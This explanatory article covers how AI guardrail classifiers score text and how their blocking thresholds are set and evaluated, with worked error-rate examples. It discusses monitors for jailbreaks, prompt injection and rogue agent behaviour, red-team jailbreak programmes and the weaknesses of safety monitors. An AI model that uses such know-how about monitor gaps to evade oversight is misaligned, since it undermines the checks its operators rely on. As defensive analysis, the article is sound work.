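# Fixed thresholds in AI guardrails: how they are set and what they mean

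## What a guardrail threshold is and how its errors are counted

An AI guardrail is a check that runs alongside an AI model and can block, flag or escalate the model's inputs or outputs. In many guardrails, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) gives each text a score, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to be harmful, or more seriously harmful. The guardrail acts when the score reaches a fixed value, called the threshold or cutoff. AI companies use such guardrails to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or computer intrusion, and online platforms use them to screen messages for abuse and fraud.

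The threshold determines both how often a guardrail misses harmful texts and how often it stops harmless ones. Lowering it catches more harmful texts but also stops more harmless ones. To judge a threshold, you need to know what the classifier's score measures and which texts were used to count the errors.

### One exchange, from text to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to switch off the logs on a company server, and the chatbot answers. The classifier gives the exchange, meaning the prompt and the answer together, a score of 0.62. The guardrail acts if the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, but lets the exchange through if the threshold is 0.7.

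The operator also decides what happens above the threshold. OpenAI's free moderation service gives developers scores between 0 and 1, and yes-or-no flags, for a model's input and output. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. A developer might filter the text, send it to a human reviewer or take action against the account. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

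Some guardrails have two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Google DeepMind in which a classifier that uses little compute scores every prompt. Prompts that score at or below the lower threshold pass, and those at or above the upper one count as attacks. A language model, which uses more compute, decides the cases in between. The language model handled fewer than 10% of prompts, yet the two together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

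The effect of a threshold depends on what the guardrail does when a score exceeds it. Anthropic uses a first threshold only for escalation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran their system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Escalating 5.5% of traffic only takes some extra computing time, but refusing that much would make a chatbot close to unusable.

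Guardrails also differ in when they produce scores. OpenAI returns scores for a generated answer once the answer is complete. The Iris Cyber Probe, a classifier from the company Reflection AI, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes it. In one example from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens of a harmful request, and the probe raises a flag at the first token above the threshold. A long session therefore has thousands of scores, and a single score above the threshold is enough to raise a flag.

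### How a classifier makes the score

A guard model is a language model whose developers have trained it to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Like any language model, it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token that could come next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow a common practice and take only the logits of the two possible answers, z_unsafe and z_safe:

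p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The exponentials make both numbers positive, and the division makes the two shares add up to 1. Logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give p = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. Logits of 13 and 11 give the same result, because p depends only on the difference between them. A threshold of 0.5 therefore selects the answer with the higher logit, and a threshold of 0.9 requires the logit for "unsafe" to be about 2.2 higher than the logit for "safe". p directly measures the weight that one model puts on one word relative to another after a particular set of instructions, although it looks like a probability of harm.

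*FlexGuard* also introduces a guard model of the same name that gives a different kind of score, a severity rating from 0 to 100. The scale has five bands of 20 points, from benign to extreme. The suggested cutoffs are 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A rating of 30 means the content is mildly harmful, not that it has a 30% chance of being harmful.

Other classifiers have a separate output for each kind of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early moderation model, which had eight small output networks on top of one shared language model. Five covered broad categories such as violence and self-harm, and three covered severe subcategories such as hateful threats. OpenAI's current service has thirteen categories. The scores need not add up to 1, since one text can be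 both hateful and violent. Each category can also have its own threshold. An operator who blocks a text when any category crosses its threshold can expect more false alarms overall than any one category produces.

A probe skips the separate guard model. It is a small classifier that reads the activations of the model it guards, meaning the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes text. The simplest version is linear:

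score = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The two-word formula above is the same function, with z_unsafe − z_safe in place of the sum. Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a linear probe on a mid-sized open model, against about 8 billion for a small separate language model. They average the score over recent tokens before comparing it with the threshold, because one stray token can produce a spike. The Iris probe instead uses a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

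### Counting the errors

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guardrail catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two error measures come from the columns. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that the guardrail flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guardrail flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. A classifier's operating point is its detection rate and false positive rate at a given threshold.

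Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, which here is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. More than nine in ten flags are false, even though the guardrail's false positive rate is only 1%. The two other quantities in the table are the base rate, which is the harmful share of all traffic (0.1%), and the flag rate, which is the flagged share of all traffic (1.09%). Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a guardrail that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for this one.

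Precision follows from the other rates:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and the detection rate stays at 90%, false flags drop to about 500 a day and precision rises to about 64%. Raising the threshold on the same classifier would usually lower the detection rate too, but even at 60% detection, precision would still be about 55%. When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate.

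Readers often overlook this because a small false positive rate sounds reassuring. Psychologists call the mistake the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models on predicting misconduct before it happens, guards against it by reporting precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. Some harms are much rarer than that. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At a base rate of 0.017%, a guardrail with 90% detection and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 1.5%.

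Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason, because test sets often contain as many harmful texts as harmless ones. In an audit commissioned by an outside company (Tuzhykov, 2026, *SITO*), a commercial safety service caught 92.5% of English social-engineering messages and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Precision was 95.7% on that set of synthetic messages, roughly half of which were harmful. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, precision would be about 18% at the same two rates. Tuzhykov reports a lower bound of 8.3% for that case, using the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty in both rates.

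A guardrail with a high detection rate can also be useless if it flags too many harmless cases. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents, compares a language-model judge with a monitor based on fixed patterns. The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless cases. The pattern monitor caught 86% of the rogue behaviour but wrongly flagged 78% of harmless cases. Only 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, so precision, the share of flags that were correct, was about 60% for the judge and 9% for the pattern monitor.

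Companies with live traffic often publish a flag rate instead, since nobody has labelled every exchange as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's 0.05% is a flag rate. It includes correct flags, so the guardrail stopped at most 0.05% of traffic by mistake, but its precision is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous system. The 0.38%, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, while the 0.05% counts refused queries. In the newer paper's side-by-side comparison, the previous-generation design refuses 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement looks much smaller.

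The unit of counting also matters within a single test. Alfano and colleagues divide long sessions into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and their test set has about fifteen harmless chunks per session. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 14% of harmless fifteen-chunk sessions. Errors within a session probably cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 1%. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by whole sessions. At their looser setting, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions and 93.1% of harmful chunks. These two figures can't be used together in the precision formula, because one counts sessions and the other counts chunks.

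### Ranking, probability and a stable cutoff

Three questions about a scored guardrail are easily confused: whether the score ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, whether it is a true probability, and whether the cutoff's error rates stay the same on the texts the guardrail receives in use. A classifier can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, an interpretation adapted from the one for patients in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016). Random scores give an area of 0.5, and perfect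 separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it alone. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 is such a change. Here are six texts before and after, with a cutoff of 0.5:

| Text | Score | Flagged at 0.5? | Squared score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0.10 | no | 0.01 | no |
| Harmless B | 0.30 | no | 0.09 | no |
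| Harmful C | 0.45 | no | 0.20 | no |
| Harmless D | 0.55 | yes | 0.30 | no |
| Harmful E | 0.70 | yes | 0.49 | no |
| Harmful F | 0.90 | yes | 0.81 | yes |

The harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless text, so AUROC is 0.89 in both cases. With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, the detection rate falls from two in three to one in three, and the false positive rate falls from one in three to zero. Moving the cutoff to 0.25, the square of 0.5, restores all the original decisions. An evaluation that reported only AUROC would not show that the guardrail's decisions change if an operator keeps the cutoff at 0.5.

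Similarly, in Tuzhykov's audit, the service's risk score for gambling harm in English had an AUROC of 1.000, so some cutoff would have separated the harmful test messages from the harmless ones without error. But the service's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages.

Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all false positive rates, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks of a particular type at a strict cutoff (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, *Beyond AUROC*, 2026). On one set of short cybersecurity requests, the Iris probe had a higher AUROC than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 (0.962 against 0.948). When Alfano and colleagues looked only at false positive rates below 10%, the Kimi K3 monitor scored slightly higher. Some providers instead report the area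 under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and detection over all thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives this figure for each of its thirteen categories. This figure also doesn't show how many errors the service makes at its actual cutoff.

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are harmful. A range from 0 to 1 is no evidence of this, since anyone can rescale arbitrary numbers to fit it. The common summary is the expected calibration error. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, who found guard models prone to overconfidence, compute it by sorting predictions into bins of equal width:

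ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

N is the number of texts and n_m the number in bin m. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and accuracy is how often that answer was right. If half of all texts fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 and the model is right on 80% of them, that bin adds 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the total. A bin with 1% of the texts can add at most 0.01, however wrong its scores are. On real traffic, the texts near a blocking threshold may well fall in a bin that small, so a low overall error is weak evidence that the scores near the threshold are reliable.

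Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier that gave every exchange in the worked example a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of them are harmful, but it could not rank any exchange above another. Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose that half the texts in a test set are harmful, and that 90% of those scored 0.9 are harmful. That score is then nine times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. If the same classifier is used on traffic that is 0.1% harmful, and the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise like those in the test set, the chance that a text scored 0.9 is harmful falls to about 0.9%. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which Chen and colleagues use to convert scores into probabilities. The classifier still ranks texts equally well, and its detection rate and false positive rate at any cutoff are unchanged.

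Those two rates do change when the kind of harmful or harmless text changes. However an organisation picked its cutoff, the false positive rate it measured on one set of harmless texts may not hold for another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 presumably harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool, built with the same filters from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the service with a million exchanges a day, that shift would raise false flags from 9,990 to between 20,000 and 36,000 and lower precision from 8% to between 2% and 4%.

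## Choosing a cutoff from an error budget, a cost ratio or test data

For the WildChat thresholds in that last test, the researchers chose a false positive budget, the share of harmless messages that a monitor could flag, and then found the score that produced it. Other organisations start from how bad each kind of error is, a summary measure on labelled test data, or the share of attacks that a low-compute first classifier must catch. Some simply keep 0.5. These procedures can give the same classifier very different cutoffs because each depends on different data and a different assumption.

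| Procedure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.5 | Nothing | Scores are true probabilities, and a miss costs as much as a false block |
| Compare costs | A cost for each kind of error | Scores are true probabilities on live traffic |
| Maximise F1, a measure that combines precision and detection | Labelled harmful and harmless texts | The test set has about the same base rate as live traffic |
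| Fix a false positive budget | Harmless texts | These texts resemble the harmless part of live traffic |
| Fix a detection floor | Harmful texts | Future attacks resemble these, and a later stage corrects false alarms |

### Keeping 0.5 or comparing costs

A cutoff of 0.5 requires no data and no decision, and some guardrail software comes with it as the default. Whether it is a sensible choice depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of blocking a harmless text. Letting it through costs p × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

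p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false block are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. A text that scores right at this cutoff is harmless 99 times out of 100, but the operator blocks it anyway because 99 false blocks are as bad as one miss. A cutoff of 0.5 is hard to defend on these grounds for a guardrail against help with weapons, since it treats a miss as no worse than one frustrated user.

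An advantage of the cost rule is that people outside the technical team can dispute the ratio. But someone has to measure the harm of a refused homework question and the harm of a successful attack in the same unit, and p has to be a true probability on live traffic. A severity rating like FlexGuard's can't replace p, and neither can a score calibrated on a test set with a different base rate.

The base rate can change the cutoff a lot. Take again the classifier calibrated on a half-harmful test set and used on traffic that is 0.1% harmful, where the odds of harm are 1 to 999 before any score. A cost ratio of 99 to 1 still puts the cutoff at a 0.01 probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 99. To reach those odds, a text needs a score that is about 10 times as common among harmful texts as among harmless ones. On the balanced test set that score is 0.91, so 0.91 is the right cutoff on the raw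 score. An operator who entered 0.01 instead would block texts whose chance of being harmful is as low as about 1 in 99,000.

Measured error rates offer a way around calibration. An operator can try every cutoff on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest average cost per text:

cost = base rate × C_FN × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × C_FP × false positive rate

For their probes on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 on missed attacks, 50 on false flags among ordinary harmless prompts, and 2 on false flags among "hard negatives", which are harmless questions about cybersecurity that look like attacks. They wanted the probe almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but accepted that it would sometimes flag a hard negative. Their list of validation data includes only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight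 of 2 affected how they compared finished classifiers, not where they put the cutoff.

The weights of 50 and 5 apply to the rates of false flags and misses. Because attacks are rare, these weights treat a single miss as much worse than a single false flag, even though the false-flag rate has ten times the weight. By the formula above, a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false flag if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is. Readers therefore need the base rate to judge such weights.

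Kramár and colleagues had started with a weight of 1 on misses. They raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the two weightings gave these results on test data:

| | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
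| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The cutoff may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs. Still, the final weights partly reflect the error rates they produced, not only a prior estimate of costs. This is reasonable, but it means the formula alone did not determine the trade-off.

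### Maximising F1 on labelled data

F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number between 0 and 1. If TP is the number of harmful texts flagged, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

F1 is high only when precision and detection are both high. A developer computes it at every candidate cutoff on a labelled test set and keeps the cutoff with the highest value. This method needs no cost estimates and avoids the problem with accuracy, since a guardrail that never flags anything has an F1 of zero.

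Choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 still implies a cost ratio. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts flagged, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of harmful texts. Flagging one more text, with a probability p of being harmful, adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction and an average of 2p to the top, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. For calibrated scores and a large test set, the best cutoff is therefore half the best F1. A classifier with an F1 near 1 gets a cutoff near 0.5, which treats a miss and a false block as equally bad. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.4 gets a cutoff of 0.2, which treats a miss as four times as bad as a false block. The quality of the classifier determines this ratio, regardless of how serious the harm is.

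F1 also depends on the share of test texts that are harmful. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) tests a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read) on 12,111 texts pooled from 16 public benchmarks. The authors work for Constellation Network and are testing their own product. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 84.44%, which means that about 73% of the texts were attacks.

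They compare a cutoff of 0.5, which they report gives the highest F1, with the cutoff that gives the highest F1 while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%. The last row below is calculated from their two error rates, for traffic in which 1% of texts are attacks.

| | Highest F1 | Highest F1 with the 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Detection rate | 98.9% | 95.4% |
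| F1 on the benchmarks | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| F1 if 1% of texts were attacks | 32% | 65% |

The cap lowers F1 slightly on the benchmarks but doubles it on traffic with few attacks. Someone who maximises F1 on a test set full of attacks will therefore tend to choose a cutoff that is too low for ordinary traffic, even when judged by F1.

The highest point is also hard to locate. Goehausen and Sousa repeated the uncapped search in five rounds, each on a different slice of about 1,450 texts, and got cutoffs of 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. F1 was nearly the same in every round, between 98.5% and 98.7%. If the scores are probabilities, a cutoff of 0.20 is right when a miss is four times as bad as a false block, and 0.65 is right when a miss is about half as bad. That is a wide range, although they describe the cutoffs as tightly clustered.

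A cap on false positives limits this drift, but someone has to choose the cap. Goehausen and Sousa call their 1% cap a deployment choice. They say that above roughly this rate, users get tired of false alarms and start to ignore or bypass a detector, but they cite no data. With a hard cap, one extra false flag can rule out a cutoff, while a weighted sum changes only slightly. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard caps, but dropped them because these jumps made results confusing.

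### Fixing a false positive budget

To set a cutoff directly from an error budget, a developer scores a sample of harmless texts and sorts the scores from high to low. With a budget of 0.1% and 10,000 texts, the guardrail may flag ten, so the cutoff goes at the tenth-highest score, which is the 99.9th percentile of the harmless scores.

Setting a cutoff from a false-positive budget requires no harmful examples, which are scarce and go out of date as attackers change their methods. It also requires no calibration, since only the order of the scores matters. In a service with a million exchanges a day, a budget of 0.1% allows about 1,000 wrongly blocked exchanges a day, and a manager can decide whether that is tolerable. A common budget also makes it possible to compare classifiers with different score scales.

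Meeting a false-positive budget does not guarantee a particular detection rate. A poor classifier can stay within a 0.1% budget and still miss most attacks, so the operator has to measure detection separately.

The result also depends on whether the sample really is harmless. Public chat logs contain some harmful requests, and a good classifier gives these the highest scores. If five of the ten highest-scoring prompts in a sample of 10,000 are harmful, a cutoff meant to allow ten false flags allows only five. The cutoff is then higher than the developer intended, and the guardrail misses more harmful prompts.

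An overall error budget doesn't control which users get the false flags. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to the same 0.1% budget on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A chemistry teacher could therefore be wrongly flagged much more often than 0.1% of the time.

### How many harmless texts a budget needs

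With 10,000 prompts and a 0.1% budget, the ten highest scores determine the cutoff. Another 10,000 prompts from the same source would have a different top ten, and so a different cutoff. The table shows how far the true false positive rate could be from 0.1%, as 95% ranges. It assumes that the prompts are independent and that future harmless traffic comes from the same source.

| Harmless prompts | Flags allowed at 0.1% | Plausible true rate |
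|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

Precision depends on the number of allowed flags, so a budget ten times smaller needs ten times as many prompts for the same relative precision. At a 1% budget, 10,000 prompts allow 100 flags, and the plausible range for the true flag rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%. The WildChat cutoffs produced rates of 2.0% to 3.6% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, far outside this range, so the two collections must differ in a way that affects the monitors.

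Real samples usually provide less information than their size suggests. If one user sent 50 versions of the same question, the developer learns little more from those 50 prompts than from one.

Checking a cutoff requires fresh texts, because the sample used to set it meets the error budget by construction. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent harmless texts is (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to harmful model outputs and credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 texts with no false flags. Ruling out 0.05% at the same confidence takes about 6,000, or about 9,500 if there is one false flag.

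Even a guardrail that meets the target will often fail such a test. With a true rate of 0.04%, the chance of no false flag in 6,000 texts is only about 9%. An operator who needs to confirm a rate just below 0.05% will therefore need many more than 6,000 texts. A small test with no failures provides very little evidence. In Kaur's example, 520 trials without a failure multiply the odds of a 0.1% rate, as against a 0.05% rate, by only 0.77.

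A clean result from a small sample can be misleading, as an experiment by Xiao (2026) shows. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier that flags an AI agent's email replies when they copy too much from earlier messages. Such checks are meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between agents. Xiao set the cutoff from 192 legitimate replies, allowing at most three false flags. Because the highest scores were tied, the resulting cutoff flagged none of the 192.

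On 192 new legitimate replies written from different templates, the same procedure led to 15 false flags (7.8%) for one language model and 69 (35.9%) for another. Zero flags in 192 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6% on replies of the same kind, and both rates were well above that. With the stricter cutoff, DonkeyRail also caught only one of the 19 replies that did pass on the instructions, down from 11 at the default of 0.5.

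Mistakes in calculating an error rate can be larger than sampling error. Xiao also recalculated the results that DonkeyRail's developers had published for 21 versions of the classifier. For one version, the developers had reported a false positive rate of 0.500036 at a cutoff of 0.5. Xiao applied the same cutoff to the stored scores and counted 23 false flags among 1,500 harmless texts, a rate of 0.015.

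The published figure came from interpolation. The developers' software listed error rates only at the scores that occurred in the data. When a score of 0.5 was not on the list, the software estimated its error rate by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring entries. This version of the classifier makes a single cut on a single feature, so it produces only two different scores. One neighbouring entry would be the real error rate of about 0.015, and the other would be a rate of 1, where the classifier flags everything. A point about halfway between them gives an error rate close to 0.5, but no cutoff produces that rate.

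The false positive rate changed in 19 of the 21 versions, and at least one of the false positive and detection rates changed in all 21. In most cases nobody would notice from the number alone. For the version with three features, the published false positive rate was 2.16% and the direct count gave 1.93%. The reliable method is to apply the exact rule the guardrail will use, including how it treats a score equal to the cutoff, and count the decisions.

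### Fixing a detection floor for a first stage

When the first classifier only escalates texts to a second one, a developer can score a collection of known attacks and set the cutoff low enough to catch, for example, 95% of them. That cutoff then determines the false positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalation to passing a request to a manager instead of declining it.

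The floor on the share of attacks the first stage catches has to be high because the second stage never receives the texts that the first one lets through. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would only raise this to 95%. The method also relies on future attacks resembling known ones. If the first stage gives a new kind of attack a low score, the attack gets through, however good the second stage is.

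The cost of false alarms at this stage is computing time:

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Raising the first cutoff would save little, since even escalating nothing would reduce compute by only 23%, and it could let more attacks through. If the first stage is a probe, it uses almost no compute, so the total is almost proportional to the share escalated and the cutoff has a much larger effect.

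Kramár and colleagues chose the two cutoffs of their cascade from a combination of computing cost and weighted error. They started with the language model deciding every prompt, then handed prompts to the probe from both ends of the score scale. The probe treated the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error for each language-model call saved. Handing over prompts could also reduce the error, because the probe was sometimes right where the language model was wrong. The error was lowest when the language model decided about 8% of prompts, although the uncertainty around most of these results was wide.

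### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Anthropic has used several of these procedures on the same kind of guardrail, one that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first published version. The researchers gave priority to stopping attacks in a prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, too much for any company to offer as a product. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it. None of the attacks they reported got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

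For the next version, which covered chemical weapons only, the researchers tried combinations of cutoffs for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within three limits on false positives: an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of at most 5% on single WildChat prompts, and an increase of at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

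This version produced the 0.38% increase in refusals mentioned earlier. The 2025 paper reports a false positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic for the same method with the broader rules on all four kinds of weapon. The same procedure can thus disrupt users several times as often when the policy covers more topics.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) replaced these limits with a simpler budget and compared four systems. The first has separate classifiers for prompts and answers, like the 2025 version. The second has one "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The third puts a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth uses a probe as the first stage, then combines the probe's score with an exchange classifier's score.

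The researchers paid outsiders to attack each system and try to get answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Threshold target | Traffic escalated | Production refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 red-team queries |
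|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | none | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% refusals on WildChat | none | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone: 0.1% on WildChat; first stage: catch the "vast majority" of red-team examples | about 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Not stated | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.0051 |

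The 0.1% target led to three different refusal rates in production, all below 0.1% and up to a factor of two apart. The classifiers evidently flagged a larger share of WildChat than of Anthropic's own traffic, and the gap was different for each. In the cascade, some of the gap may come from the first stage, which passes some texts that the second stage alone would have flagged. The budget gave the classifiers a common setting for comparison, but it did not predict how often users would be refused.

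The paper does not state the threshold target for the production system. That system refused more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade (0.050% against 0.038% and 0.036%), so its lower vulnerability rate could come partly from a stricter cutoff. The systems also guarded different Claude models, which makes their results harder to compare.

Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, although that figure also includes correct refusals. The summary also calls it an 87% drop, based on the mismatched comparison with the 0.38% from 2025. Within the four-way comparison, refusals fell by about 32%.

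The vulnerability counts are also small. If the queries were independent, a system as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade would average about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would show one or none about half the time. The evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade is therefore weak. The evidence that it is more robust than the last generation is somewhat better, since a system with the last generation's vulnerability rate would show one or none about 12% of the time.

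For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight test questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

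## Reading a provider's default settings

Anthropic builds its own guardrails and has described how it set many of the thresholds. Most organisations use a guardrail that comes with a cloud service and choose between settings such as "Medium" and "Block few". To judge such a setting, you need to know what scale it refers to, which scores it blocks, whether it is on by default and how many errors it makes, but providers publish only some of this information.

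OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free service, describes a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that sort the answers of Google's Gemini models into four levels. Microsoft also uses four levels in Foundry, its platform for AI applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers two kinds of filter in its Bedrock service. The older kind, described in *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, has four levels. The newer kind, which AWS launched in June 2026, returns numbers (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026).

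| Service | Scale | Default | Numeric cutoff | Error figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Score from 0 to 1 per category, plus flags | Flags only; the developer decides what to block | Not public | A ranking measure per category |
| Google | Probability and severity, four levels each | Off since Gemini 2.5 | Not public | None in the guides |
| Microsoft | Severity, four levels | Medium | None; Microsoft defines the levels in words | None in the guides |
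| Amazon, older filters | Confidence, four levels | Medium for most harms in the web console | Not public | Some in blog posts |
| Amazon, newer checks | Strength of match, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 | None | The customer chooses it | None in the guides |

### Which setting blocks the most

"High" has opposite meanings at different providers. At Google and Microsoft, the setting names the lowest level that the filter acts on, so a High threshold blocks only the top level. At Amazon, it names the strength of the filter, so High blocks a text even if the classifier has only low confidence that it is harmful.

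| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon, older filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the most | Block low and above | Low | High |
| In between | Block medium and above | Medium | Medium |
| Blocks the least | Block only high | High | Low |

Microsoft mixes up the direction of the severity scale in its own documentation. In its table of settings, it calls Low the "least restrictive", although Low flags mild, moderate and severe content, and High the "most restrictive", although High flags only the most severe content. It also advises customers configuring guardrails to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", and then adjust downward, which would mean starting with the setting that blocks the least.

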